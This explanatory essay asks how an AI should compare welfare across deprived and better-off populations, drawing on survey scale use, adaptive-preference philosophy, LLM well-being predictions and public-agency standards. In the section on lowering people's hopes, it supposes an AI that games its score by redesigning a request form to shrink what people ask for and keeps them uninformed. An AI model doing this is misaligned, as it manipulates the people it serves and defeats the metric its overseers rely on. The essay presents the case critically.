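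The relative sizes of the effects were less stable. Unemployment and low income reliably went with lower satisfaction, but the amount of income that would make up for losing a job varied substantially with small changes in the assumed steps. An AI needs that figure to weigh lost jobs against lost income. It may also undervalue income because of how some people use the scale. Barrington-Leigh (2024) shows that some people use only a few of the points, that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does so, and that researchers have underestimated the benefit of income as a result.

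### Does economic growth make people happier?

Changing standards are also central to a long dispute about income. Within a country, people with higher incomes are more satisfied with their lives. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, analysed World Values Survey answers from 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. Respondents rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 10 and placed their household on one of ten steps in their country's income distribution. Each step up was associated with 0.217 more points of satisfaction, or almost 2 points between the bottom step and the top.

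People in richer countries report higher satisfaction than people in poorer ones. Yet the economist Richard Easterlin observed that a country's average satisfaction tends to stay flat over decades of economic growth, a pattern now called the Easterlin paradox. Stevenson and Wolfers, among others, dispute this. According to Prati and Senik, the trend is flat in most developed countries and in some fast-growing countries, such as India and Bangladesh, but not in China or in Central and Eastern Europe.

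Where the trend is flat, there are two main explanations. Easterlin's is the *hedonic treadmill*: satisfaction depends on the gap between what people have and what they aspire to, so if both rise together, people feel no better. The alternative is *rescaling*, in which people do feel better but become stricter about what deserves an 8. Write c for a person's circumstances, a for their aspirations, h for how they feel and f for how they turn a feeling into a number. Then

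- on the treadmill, answer = f(h(c, a));
- with rescaling, answer = f(h(c), a).

Aspirations change how people feel in the first formula, but only how they report their feelings in the second. If Southside's power supply rose from 6 hours to 12 and reported satisfaction stayed at 7, the treadmill explanation would be that the extra hours had brought no lasting happiness. Under rescaling, they would have brought lasting happiness, but the survey would not have measured it.

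Prati and Senik try to recover how satisfied people actually felt by using their ratings of their own past. Suppose someone answered 6 last year, answers 6 now, and on looking back rates last year at 5. If the whole scale has shifted, their satisfaction has risen by one point, to 7 on the old scale. When they applied this method to American surveys from 1959 to 2008, the corrected series rose with national income and human development, more or less closely depending on how they assumed the scale had changed, and the Easterlin paradox disappeared. In Ukraine, average reported satisfaction was the same in 2023 as in 2018, but the corrected index shows that the Russian invasion significantly lowered satisfaction. The Ukrainian result is more persuasive, since few people would believe that the war had left Ukrainians as satisfied as before.

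However, the method assumes rescaling and cannot prove it. Prati and Senik say that both explanations fit the same observations, and they do not estimate how much each contributes. Easterlin thought that people rating their past remember their old income but judge it by their present aspirations, which would produce the same rating of 5. People's memories are also biased. In *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, Prati and Senik examined the recollections of more than 60,000 adults in four countries and found that, on average, people overstated how much their lives had improved. Happy people overstated their improvement, while unhappy people overstated their decline. The correction allows for a constant average error in memory, but an error that depends on a person's current mood is harder to remove.

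### Can a language model predict how satisfied people are?

An AI will often have no survey of the people it affects and will have to infer their welfare from other information. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, tested four models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B) on 64,000 World Values Survey respondents, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. Each model predicted a person's life satisfaction from a profile that included their country, income, health and employment. The models were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for a standard regression, which had the advantage of learning from other respondents' answers. All four models were least accurate for people whose satisfaction was 4 or lower.

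The models also understated the differences between countries. After adjusting for individual characteristics such as income and health, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that countries' actual satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below that of the United States to 1.0 above. The models' predictions mostly fell within half a point of the United States. They put satisfaction in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe only modestly below average, although people there reported some of the lowest satisfaction in the survey. They also failed to predict the unusually high satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru.

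The models also predicted that income would affect satisfaction almost equally in less and more developed countries, when it actually made a much larger difference in less developed ones. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues told Claude that satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa is typically lower than in most other regions, its predictions for four African countries improved but still did not fully match the survey. Its predictions for some countries elsewhere also changed.

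Newer models still predict answers that are too similar across people. In September 2026, Powdthavee gave profiles of all 93,901 respondents to six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Within income groups, the predictions varied 24% to 60% less than the real answers. Methods that make one best guess per person tend to do this, and Powdthavee's regressions did too. The models reproduced the broad pattern that satisfaction varies more among the poor than among the better-off. They slightly exaggerated the effect of income, at 0.239 to 0.284 points per income step. Powdthavee studied the spread of answers, so his results don't show whether newer models still understate the average differences between countries.

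A model can mispredict a survey answer without being wrong about welfare. Mexicans' high answers may reflect happier lives, more generous grading or both, and a model that predicted every answer perfectly would also reproduce the misleading contrast between Kerala and Bihar. The error about income is harder to explain this way, because if everyone in a country grades generously by the same amount, the generosity cancels out when researchers compare richer and poorer people there. An AI with this error would underestimate how much a little more money helps in a place like Southside.

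Inferring welfare from what people write does not avoid these problems. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026) compares countries on an index drawn from online text and on the World Values Survey. Egypt and Ukraine tend to score low on both. Greece appears very happy online, with little depression or anxiety, but scores below average in the survey. The people who write online may differ from those who answer surveys. Southside's residents, for example, have fewer hours in which to charge a phone, so they may write less online. The published version of Pataranutaporn and colleagues' study, *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025), concludes that models should not replace people's own reports.

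### Which answers can an AI compare?

The safest self-reports to compare are changes within each population over a short period. Suppose that in each town

answer = s + t × welfare,

where s is the town's shifter and t its stretcher. If a two-hour cut lowers welfare by some amount, the average answer falls by t times that amount, and s drops out. The AI can then compare the falls in the two towns even if their usual answers mean different things, as long as t is similar in both or calibration questions have corrected for it. A large shock can break the comparison by changing how people grade, as seems to have happened in Ukraine.

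Such comparisons could be enough for an AI that only adds up welfare, because a utilitarian total requires comparable units but not comparable starting points. An AI that applies an absolute standard has to find out who is below a common minimum, so it needs to know the starting point, s, as well as the unit, t. Uncorrected averages from two countries provide neither.

Anchoring vignettes can help compare levels across countries, most credibly on concrete matters such as mobility, eyesight or the reliability of electricity, which a short description can convey with little ambiguity. They can also show which countries to leave out of a comparison. *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national incomparability of survey measures* uses them to identify which of nine European countries have respondents who use a scale differently from the rest. Overall life satisfaction can support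 a rough comparison between countries, preferably alongside measures of health and income. An AI that uses it to weigh one harm against another should work with a range of values, since small changes in the assumed scale can change the result.

If Southside's residents still reported feeling as good as Northside's after all these corrections, an AI would have good reason to believe them. But it would still need temperature readings to know whether 6 hours of power a day keeps the clinic's vaccines cold.

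## Are preferences shaped by deprivation a safe guide for an AI?

Even if an AI knew exactly what people in both towns wanted, it would still have to decide whether their wants were a good guide to their welfare. Suppose a fault has left Northside with 22 hours of electricity a day, while Southside has its usual 6. Northside's households want their 24 hours back. Southside's households would like 7, and most of them don't think to hope for more. A new generator can supply two more hours a day to every household in one of the towns. If the AI adds up the hours people want but lack, it gets 2,000 a day in Northside and 1,000 in Southside, so it sends the power to Northside.

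Philosophers call a preference like Southside's an *adaptive preference*, meaning one that people formed or lowered because they had few options. The argument against relying on such preferences has four steps:

1. People who have long had few options often come to want less than they otherwise would.
2. A measure of welfare based on preferences records a loss only where people lack something they want.
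3. Such a measure therefore records little loss among people who have adapted to deprivation.
4. An AI that sends resources where the measure shows the greatest loss will send less to those people.

The first step concerns what people want rather than how satisfied they are. German panel data suggest that poverty keeps making people dissatisfied, but dissatisfied people may still have stopped hoping for anything better.

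### What is wrong with an adapted preference?

The philosopher Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preferences". His 1982 essay *Sour grapes* discusses the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced that he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. The preface to Elster's book *Sour Grapes* describes an extreme case in which people's wants adapt to anything. Every policy would then satisfy them, so the advice to satisfy people's wants would give no guidance.

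Elster objects that these preferences form without the person's control or awareness. He does not object to "character planning", in which people deliberately train themselves to want less. This distinction matters less for an AI that allocates electricity, because if a mother in Southside deliberately stops wanting a refrigerator to spare herself disappointment, the AI will record the same small loss as if she had deceived herself.

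In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) criticizes the use of desires to measure welfare. He distinguishes desiring something from valuing it, since a person can value something and still learn to be happy without it. People who have been badly treated, he writes, "come to lack the courage to desire" what others desire with confidence, so the absence of a desire may reflect only a lack of hope. The economist Lionel Robbins seems to have thought that nobody could compare different people's desires scientifically. Sen thinks the comparison is possible but misleading: "The issue is not impossibility, but distortion." He still accepts desires as evidence, in some contexts, of what people value.

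In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women she met in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government awareness programme, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

Nussbaum thinks Elster's account condemns too many preferences. Children who want to fly like birds or become great opera singers usually drop the idea when they find that they can't, and are probably better off for it. She argues that we need an account of what people have a right to in order to explain why a serf's acceptance of his place is worse. Her own account is a list of central capabilities, including health, bodily integrity and political liberties. When a society chooses its basic principles, she would ignore habitual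 preferences to go without something on the list, but not equally habitual preferences to have it.

Serene Khader's definition, which Ingrid Robeyns quotes in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, also refers to what is good for people, but in less detail. For Khader, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and we do not think she would have formed it in better ones. Southside's modest request would meet this definition if 7 hours were too few to keep its people healthy. A resident's lack of interest in television probably would not, even if she had never had the chance to watch it.

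Expectations can also distort preferences upwards. Nussbaum notes that privileged people get used to being looked after and may be unusually discontented when the help stops. Khader's definition doesn't cover cases like Northside's wish for a 24th hour, because that wish doesn't conflict with anyone's flourishing. An AI that corrected only for wants that are too low could therefore still give too much weight to unusually high ones.

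### Have these people really come to want less?

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, rejects the first step of the argument in most of the cases that philosophers discuss. She says critics confuse preferences with felt desires, such as cravings that hurt when they go unsatisfied. By a preference she means a disposition to choose one thing over another after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. On her account, the fox always had the same ranking:

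- grapes and no frustration;
- no grapes and no frustration;
- no grapes and frustration.

A fox cannot reach the grapes he wants most, so he talks himself out of craving them and settles for the next best thing. When the grapes come within reach, he jumps for them, which suggests that he preferred them all along.

Baber reads Nussbaum's cases the same way. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln and did not protest when women got less pay for heavier work. Nussbaum thinks she lacked a sense that this was wrong. Baber calls that speculative and suggests that Jayamma saw how things went for women like her, concluded that she couldn't get a better job and avoided pointless frustration. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. In Baber's reading, she would have preferred a home without beatings, but she believed her only alternative was destitution, which she considered worse. She left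 when it turned out that her family would take her back. Baber thinks the women of Andhra Pradesh had always preferred clean water to dirty water, and that the programme taught them they could get it.

Baber accepts that preferences sometimes change. During a bank robbery in Stockholm in 1973, several hostages became attached to their captors and defended them even after their release. Unlike Vasanti, they did not escape when they had the chance. Baber thinks such cases are rare.

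Some of Baber's explanations are speculative. In Nigeria, the share of women who said that a husband may beat his wife fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. Baber suggests that many of the earlier respondents were reporting the local rules and had not yet learned that people elsewhere live by different ones. She may be right, but the women's values could also have changed. Robeyns reports Tania Burchardt's study of British people born in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether those who could stay in full-time education at 16 did so. This looks like preferences adapting to deprivation, but Baber could reply that poorer pupils had reason to expect less from staying on. Robeyns also quotes David Clark's view that the evidence gives "only limited support" to the adaptation argument.

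If Baber is right, a household in Southside prefers 12 hours of power to 6 even if it never asks for 12. A measure based on its informed preferences would then record a loss, while one based on its requests would not. But the AI would still not know how large the loss was. Southside's households prefer 8 hours to 6 and Northside's prefer 24 to 22, but the AI cannot determine from these rankings alone which town should get the generator. Baber acknowledges that her theory does not provide a way to allocate scarce resources, and adds that Nussbaum's list doesn't either.

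Philosophers also disagree about what "informed" means. For Baber, the relevant information includes knowledge of other moral codes as well as facts. Nussbaum argues that any acceptable procedure for correcting preferences already contains values, such as equal respect and freedom from intimidation, and so is not a real alternative to a theory of what is good for people. She is probably right that choosing the procedure requires value judgements, but this does not mean the procedure gives wrong answers, and she expects the two approaches to agree on a good deal.

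### Does the origin of a preference matter?

The philosopher Dale Dorsey objects that adaptation by itself explains nothing and should not decide between theories of welfare. Nussbaum's would-be opera singer and the serf have both stopped wanting what they couldn't get, yet only the serf's case seems troubling. If that is because of what each has lost, then the loss, rather than the adaptation, explains the problem. An objective list theorist will already think Southside is badly off. A desire theorist may disagree, and how the preferences arose does not show that either is wrong.

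This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the fox refutes preference theories of welfare. An AI designer has the more practical problem of deciding how much to infer from a Southside resident's answer, and for that the origin of a preference does matter. Contentment is good evidence that 6 hours are enough only if people would be less content when 6 hours were too few. Suppose the AI starts with a 50% estimate that 6 hours are enough, and that 80% of residents would call themselves content if 6 hours were enough and 70% would if 6 hours were too few. One resident saying she is content should then raise the AI's estimate to only about 53%. A complaint would be somewhat more informative, raising the estimate that 6 hours are *not* enough from 50% to 60%.

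An AI could therefore give little weight to Southside's silence without taking a position on what welfare is. It would still have to find out by other means whether the supply was adequate.

### Who decides that a preference is adaptive?

Many critics worry that calling poor people's preferences deformed allows outsiders to overrule them. A development worker who thinks this of a woman's preferences may stop listening to her, and she then loses her say as well as her opportunities. Elizabeth Barnes has similarly objected that outsiders can dismiss disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as mere adaptation. An AI could make this mistake on a much larger scale. Suppose the town of Southside turned down a new power line because it preferred to spend the money on a school. An AI that treated every refusal as a symptom of deprivation could never learn that it had misjudged what the town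 needed.

Khader uses the concept herself but warns of three mistakes, which Robeyns summarises. Outsiders may treat an external constraint as a psychological problem, as Baber thinks Nussbaum did with Jayamma. They may misread a trade-off, such as Vasanti's between safety and shelter. Or they may fail to recognise a good life because it belongs to an unfamiliar culture or class.

Nussbaum answers the charge of paternalism by saying that her goal is to give people opportunities, which they remain free not to use. She describes Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman who regretted having given up the veil but strongly opposed making all Pakistani women wear one. Nussbaum also points out that oppressed people have themselves used the idea that deprivation shapes preferences. Jawaharlal Nehru, writing in a British prison, said that Indians under colonial rule had developed "the mentality of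 a good country-house servant", and he saw this as a reason to seek independence.

But offering an opportunity may not be enough. Robeyns points out that people with adaptive preferences may believe that an option isn't really open to them, or that they shouldn't take it. If the power company offered Southside a longer supply and few households signed up, the reason might be this kind of pessimism, so their choice might not show an AI how much they would value the extra hours.

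Khader argues that someone who suspects a group has adaptive preferences should first discuss with its members how those preferences affect their basic flourishing. If the suspicion holds up, that person and the group should look for a strategy for change together. According to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader also denies that people with such preferences lack autonomy. She can therefore question a preference without treating the person who holds it as incapable of making decisions.

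Deliberation seems the best reply to the paternalism objection, because suspecting that people's preferences have adapted to deprivation becomes a reason to talk to them rather than ignore them. But an AI that must allocate power tonight has no time to hold the discussion first. Deliberation can also reproduce the adaptation it is meant to correct. Robeyns notes that a group with low aspirations may leave an important capability off its list because its members consider it unachievable.

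### What can an AI learn from people's choices?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common way of inferring preferences from people's choices, called Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people usually choose what is best for them but sometimes make random errors. The probability of a choice c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)]),

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option.

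Suppose Southside's households can apply for a longer supply. Each would gain 3 units of utility from it, and applying takes effort worth 1 unit. They have learned from experience that only one application in ten succeeds, so the expected utility of applying is 0.1 × 3 − 1 = −0.7, compared with 0 for not applying. With β = 1, about a third of households will apply. Now suppose the AI assumes that everyone expects their application to succeed. From the same number of applications, it will infer that the longer supply is worth only 0.3 units to each household, a tenth of the true value, because 0.3 − 1 is also −0.7.

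More data of the same kind would not correct this, because any number of households with the same beliefs would produce the same pattern. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that even a bias towards simpler explanations does not separate what people want from the mistakes they make. The AI in this example would do better to ask people how likely they think an application is to succeed. It could also guarantee that applications will succeed and see who applies, which is close to the test that Baber's theory requires. Baber defends preferences as a measure of welfare, but her argument does not justify inferring them from ordinary behaviour. She says that people's choices may reveal their preferences among breakfast cereals but often do not in major life decisions.

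A model trained on ratings from people in poor areas could learn to give them unambitious advice. Suppose a shopkeeper in a poor district asks a chatbot what to do about evening power cuts. One answer recommends buying lamps, and another explains how to petition for more hours of electricity. Local raters might mark the second answer as unhelpful because they have never known a petition to work.

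Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the broader approach behind these methods, which they call *preferentist*. It assumes that people's behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of their preferences, and that rationality means maximising expected utility. It holds that an AI serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that an AI serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preferences change over time and between contexts, that people construct them from values and reasons, and that expected utility theory provides no basis for judging which preferences are acceptable. People's combined preferences may therefore be a poor guide to their welfare.

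They propose that developers align each AI with norms suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those norms. The AI in the two towns might act as a public grid operator, with norms such as supplying clinics first and giving notice of power cuts. An operator that follows these norms would keep Southside's clinic running whether or not anyone there asks it to.

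Under the proposal, deprivation can still affect how people negotiate. Residents used to 6 hours of electricity might settle for a guarantee of 8 when they could have had 12, and Northside would probably negotiate with more confidence. But asking people to judge a rule is different from asking what they want. Someone who has given up hoping for more electricity may still think it unfair that the other town has four times as much. Sen's distinction between desiring and valuing suggests that deprivation may distort such judgements less than it distorts desires, although people can also come to accept unfair rules.

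### What if the AI lowers people's hopes?

Besides interpreting preferences that deprivation has already shaped, an AI can change what people want. Ruan (2026) warns in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create, intensify or narrow.

Suppose developers score the AI by the share of requested hours of electricity that it supplies. Southside's households request 12 hours and receive 6, so the score is 50%. The AI then redesigns the request form to remove every option above 6 hours. After a few months people stop thinking about longer options and ask for 6, and the score rises to 100% though they still receive only 6 hours. If a programme like the one in Andhra Pradesh led households asking for 6 hours to ask for 12, the score would fall from 100% to 50%, so the AI would have a reason to keep them uninformed.

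This could have happened without anyone intending it, because the AI may have tried several forms and kept the one with the highest score. Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from desires that someone else deliberately induces, but Southside's new preference fits neither category neatly. The households are still as badly off as if someone had set out to manipulate them.

Developers could instead judge the AI by what people wanted before they used it. The AI would then gain nothing by shrinking the form, because 6 hours would still be compared with the original 12. But this method would also preserve wants that deprivation had already lowered and ignore anything people had learned since.

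Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that developers should govern how an AI influences preferences over time. They describe preferences as layered, from short-term wants through practical goals and personal identity to lasting values, and say that interaction with technology can change every layer. In their model, an AI's actions affect both the state of the world and how people evaluate it. They argue that the resulting changes in preferences should be coherent, be grounded in good information and keep manipulation within set limits. People should also be able to endorse the changes on reflection and have more power to act as a result.

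Reflective endorsement is a weak safeguard for Southside, since residents who have fully adapted may sincerely endorse their modest wants. Requiring good information is more useful. A form that hides the 12-hour option fails that requirement, whatever residents later say they prefer. Banning all influence would not work, because every form steers people's choices to some extent. Kanwal and Tran also note that institutions legitimately shape preferences, for example when they discourage smoking.

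### Choosing from more options

An AI could learn more by letting people try alternatives. It might give a sample of Southside's households 12 hours of supply a day for a year, then ask whether they would go back to 6. Nussbaum relies on similar evidence when she says that women who have learned to read do not wish to lose the ability, and that people who have gained health care or political liberties do not want to give them up. Elster holds that merely adaptive preferences can reverse, as when someone prefers the city while living there and the country after moving there. Preferences based on learning and experience are less likely to reverse.

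A refusal to go back would be strong evidence that the households had wanted more power than they had asked for, but it would not show how badly they needed it. Northside's households would also refuse to give up their 24 hours, and loss aversion could make people as unwilling to give up a luxury as a necessity. To judge need, the AI would have to look at how people in each town used the extra hours, for example whether they kept medicines cold or lit an empty shop.

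The trial could also show that some people want less. If a household has lived with both 6 hours and 12, and can have either at the same price with no risk of losing the offer later, deprivation is a weak explanation for choosing 6. An AI would need another reason to overrule that choice, such as the welfare of a child who had no say in it.

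## How have health, poverty and safety agencies chosen between local and universal standards?

Public agencies have compared harms across populations for decades, using baselines that anyone can inspect. Health statisticians need a reference lifespan to calculate how many years of life are lost to an early death. Economists who assess safety measures need a monetary value for a lower risk of dying, and the World Bank needs an income threshold for counting someone as poor. Ethics committees have to decide what care researchers owe the patients they study. People in all these fields have argued over whether to apply one standard everywhere or let it vary with local conditions.

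### How many years does a death at 60 cost?

Health statisticians often measure early deaths in *years of life lost*. They multiply the number of deaths at each age by the remaining life expectancy at that age, which they take from a life table, then add up the results.

The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which measures death and illness in every country, uses one reference table for the whole world. Researchers built the 2019 table from the lowest death rate at each age in any country with more than 5 million people, according to *The Burden of Disease due to COVID-19 (BoCO-19)*, so it describes an imaginary population. In the 2010 table, which *Quantifying years of life lost in Australia* uses, a newborn of either sex could expect to live 86.02 years.

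Suppose a woman in a low-income country dies of a stroke at 60. Under the 2019 reference table, a person of that age has about 30 years left to live, so her death counts as a loss of about 30 years, as would the same death in a rich country. If each country's own table were used instead, her death might count as a loss of 17 years and the one in the rich country as a loss of 25, almost 50% more.

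Researchers who use national figures can also go wrong by subtracting the age at death from life expectancy at birth, a mistake that matters most in poor countries. By this method, a woman who dies at 60 in Germany loses about 23.4 years and a man 18.6, according to the German paper *Years of life lost*. In a country where life expectancy at birth is 60, the same death would count as no loss. But life expectancy at birth is low there partly because many children die, and someone who has reached 60 may well have 17 years left. Subtraction ignores this and gives biased results, as *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* points out.

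The case for a reference table rests on what it represents, which *Reflection on modern methods* describes as how long a person could live without avoidable health risks and with appropriate health care. The World Health Organization (WHO) set its standard higher, at the highest national life expectancy projected for 2050, because some deaths are preventable even where death rates are lowest. A national table includes a country's existing risks in the standard. If the clinics in the woman's country closed and life expectancy at 60 fell by two years, more people would die, but each death at 60 would count as 15 lost years instead of 17.

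National tables are better for predicting what a policy will achieve. A stroke unit that saved the woman would probably give her about 17 more years, not the 30 by which her life fell short of a long one, because she would still face her country's other risks. *Dutch DALYs, current and future burden of disease in the Netherlands* uses Dutch tables to show how much health Dutch policies could gain, but treats a reference table as the proper option for comparing countries. An AI that used national tables to measure need would conclude that people with short life expectancies have less to lose.

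The choice of life table also affects how diseases rank. In the same country, a death at age 5 might count as 60 years lost under the local table and about 84 under the reference table, an increase of 40%. The loss from a death at age 60 would rise by 76%, so diseases of later life would move up the ranking.

### Should a poor person's safety have a lower price?

Economists who compare the costs and benefits of safety measures often use the *value of a statistical life*. They infer it from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying:

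value of a statistical life = amount a person will pay ÷ reduction in risk.

Suppose safer wiring would reduce each household's risk of a fatal fire by 1 in 10,000 in both towns. Northside households would each pay up to $150 for it, which implies a value of $1.5 million per life. Southside households would each pay up to $10, which implies $100,000. If the wiring costs $50 per household, it passes a cost-benefit test in Northside but fails in Southside, although the danger is the same.

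These two values span the range that caused a dispute at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. While drafting a chapter on the costs of climate change for the panel's second major report, the economist David Pearce and his colleagues valued lives at $1.5 million in the richest countries and as little as $100,000 in poorer ones, according to New Scientist's *Global row over value of human life* (1995).

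The table shows how much the choice could matter. Suppose climate change causes 1,000 deaths in rich countries and 10,000 in poor ones, and a fifth of the world's people are rich. The uniform value is the average across the world's population, or 0.2 × $1.5 million + 0.8 × $100,000 = $380,000.

| | Deaths | Cost with income-adjusted values | Cost with a uniform value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | 1,000 | $1.5 billion | $0.38 billion |
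| Poor countries | 10,000 | $1.0 billion | $3.8 billion |

With income-adjusted values, the poor countries have ten times as many deaths but a smaller calculated loss. Aubrey Meyer, a British campaigner, complained in Down To Earth's *Choppy weather at climate meet* of the "absurd monetary bias" in the economists' method. The Global Commons Institute (GCI) further objected in its own submission that developing countries had no responsibility for causing climate change, so the analysts were setting a low price on harm that other people would inflict.

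Pearce called the dispute "scientific correctness versus political correctness". He told Times Higher Education that the chapter only reported that people value risks differently and that income affects how they value them. He said that assessing everyone equally would mean "allocating all our national income to life-saving". This expense would be a serious problem if every country had to use the richest countries' value, but a much smaller one if they used an average.

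Pearce's defence works better when people are spending their own money. A uniform value of $380,000 would justify charging each Southside household up to $38 for the wiring, even though the household would rather pay $10 and spend the rest on food. But Southside households don't buy protection from climate change out of their own budgets. If other people's emissions put them at risk, the amount they could afford to pay to avoid that risk is a poor measure of what they have lost.

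The IPCC moved towards uniform values. According to IPCC's *The Use of Average Damages*, its next major report discussed estimating the money value of a risk in different countries and applying the average to all of them. IPCC (2007) says the report recommended uniform values for studies that put a price on lives. Some economists instead keep the income-adjusted figures and multiply them by equity weights, which make a poorer person's dollar count for more.

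Agencies still use both local and universal standards. Regulators within one country have generally assigned the same value to preventing any resident's death, so making a road safer counts for as much per death prevented in a poor district as in a rich one. Economists who compare countries commonly scale that value by national income. A poor American therefore gets the average American's value, while a poor Nigerian gets a value based on Nigerian incomes. It is hard to see why a national border should make that difference if both analyses measure the same loss.

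### Is poverty the same everywhere?

The World Bank's international poverty line is an absolute standard, the same for everyone, but the Bank derives it from local standards. The line is $3.00 per person per day, adjusted for price differences between countries, and around 1 in 10 people live below it, according to the World Bank's *Measuring Poverty*. To set it, the Bank collects governments' national poverty lines and chooses a level typical of the poorest countries. World Bank (2025) describes the line as capturing how those countries define poverty.

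The line can therefore rise when governments change how they define poverty. Before June 2025 it was $2.15, based on 1,381 national lines from 157 countries. For the new line, World Bank researchers used 1,747 lines from 163 countries. They also had new data on prices and household incomes. The Bank's estimate of the number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million, or from 9.0% to 10.5% of the world's population, as reported in fundsforNGOs' *World Bank Revises Global Poverty Figures Upward with New Data* (2025).

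Those 125 million people had not suddenly become poorer. The Bank based its new figures for Pakistan on the same 2018–19 household survey as before, and ProPakistani (2025) quoted an explanation that they did not reflect "a deterioration in living standards". Pakistan still uses its own line to assess poverty and target programmes at home. This fits the Bank's advice, quoted by Nukta, to use the international line mainly for comparing countries and not for guiding domestic policy.

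The Bank calls its international poverty line of $3.00 a day "an extremely low bar". It also publishes lines of $4.20 and $8.30, which are typical of lower- and upper-middle-income countries, and a *societal poverty line* that rises with a country's income. The societal line is either the international line or roughly $1 a day plus half the country's median daily income or consumption, whichever is higher. It is $3 where the median is $4 a day and $11 where the median is $20, so someone living on $5 a day is poor in the second country but not in the first.

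For 2015, the World Bank counted about 2.1 billion people below the societal poverty line and about 736 million below the international line, which was then $1.90 a day. The roughly 1.4 billion people between the two lines could buy more than the very poorest but had much less than others in their own country.

A poverty line that rises with median income makes sense if living decently costs more in a richer place. Where employers advertise only online, a person without a phone may be unable to find work, but lacking a phone would matter less where employers hire at the village market. The line also falls in a recession. If the median fell from $20 a day to $10, the societal line would fall from $11 to $6, and a pensioner whose income stayed at $7 would no longer count as poor.

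In the two towns, local baselines hid Southside's deprivation. The societal line does not hide the deprivation of the world's poorest people, because it can never fall below $3.00. Local conditions can only raise the line, which counts more people as poor.

### What do researchers owe the patients they study?

The best-known dispute over local standards in medicine began with a 1994 trial called ACTG 076, which showed that the drug AZT reduces the risk of a pregnant woman passing HIV to her child. The transmission rate fell from 25.5% to 8.3%, according to *A time for new north–south relationships in global health*. AZT soon became standard care in rich countries. But the treatment started early in pregnancy, included an intravenous dose and cost far more than most health systems in Africa could afford.

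Researchers therefore tested shorter, cheaper courses of AZT in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean, and gave many women in the comparison groups a placebo. Ethics rules would not have allowed this in the United States, where every woman in a trial could have got AZT from her own doctor.

The placebo did no harm relative to the local baseline of no treatment, but great harm relative to the best proven care. If the rates in ACTG 076 had held elsewhere, 255 of every 1,000 women on placebo would have passed HIV to their children, compared with 83 of every 1,000 on the full course of AZT, a difference of 172 infected children per 1,000 women.

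In her 1997 editorial *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*, Angell argued that researchers must give comparison groups the best current treatment, not the local one. She compared the trials with the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service watched poor Black men go without treatment for syphilis from 1932 to 1972. Defenders of that study had also said the men probably wouldn't have been treated anyway.

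The defenders of the AZT trials had four arguments, which the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission set out in *Ethical Issues in International Research*:

- The usual care in these countries was no treatment, so joining a trial left the women no worse off.
- A trial with a placebo needed fewer participants and would give useful results sooner.
- The full course would remain too expensive, so comparing the short course with it would tell these countries little.
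- If the short course worked, governments could offer it to all pregnant women with HIV.

The AIDS researcher David Ho defended the trials in *Time* and cited the Ugandan doctor Edward Mbidde, who had called the imposition of Western views "ethical imperialism". *It is not just about “the trial”* recounts the worry of others that a short course might be much better than nothing but look like a failure compared with the full course, and that health authorities might then reject it.

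Only the first of the four arguments relies on a local baseline for harm, and it is the weakest. It treats the women's lack of AZT as fixed, although the sponsors could have supplied the drug to everyone in the trial. Tuskegee is an imperfect comparison, because its researchers deceived the men and continued the study for decades after penicillin became available. But it shows that "they would have gone untreated anyway" can't by itself justify a study. The other arguments concern what a health ministry with little money needs to know, and someone could accept them while agreeing that the women on placebo suffered a serious loss.

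The trials found that short-course AZT worked significantly better than a placebo. Another trial in Thailand, also sponsored by the US National Institutes of Health, compared the new treatment with the standard one rather than a placebo. That trial weakens the claim that researchers had no alternative to using placebos, though it does not show that the alternative would have been as quick everywhere.

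### What the Declaration of Helsinki requires

The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' organisations, publishes the main international code for medical research, the Declaration of Helsinki. The 2000 revision advocated using placebos only where no proven treatment exists, according to the association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*. *Microbicides Development Programme* describes how the UK's Nuffield Council, a US commission and the United Nations AIDS programme all published guidance that departed from this standard. The association allowed more exceptions in 2008 and 2013, which the Latin American bioethics network RedBioética UNESCO (2024) considered a loss of protection for participants.

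The 2024 version keeps best proven care as the default. Researchers may give a comparison group something less, including a placebo, if no proven treatment exists. If one does exist, they need compelling scientific reasons, and going without the best proven treatment must not expose participants to additional risks of serious or irreversible harm. The rule makes no exception for local poverty. A trial like those of the 1990s would be very hard to justify under it, since HIV infection is both serious and irreversible.

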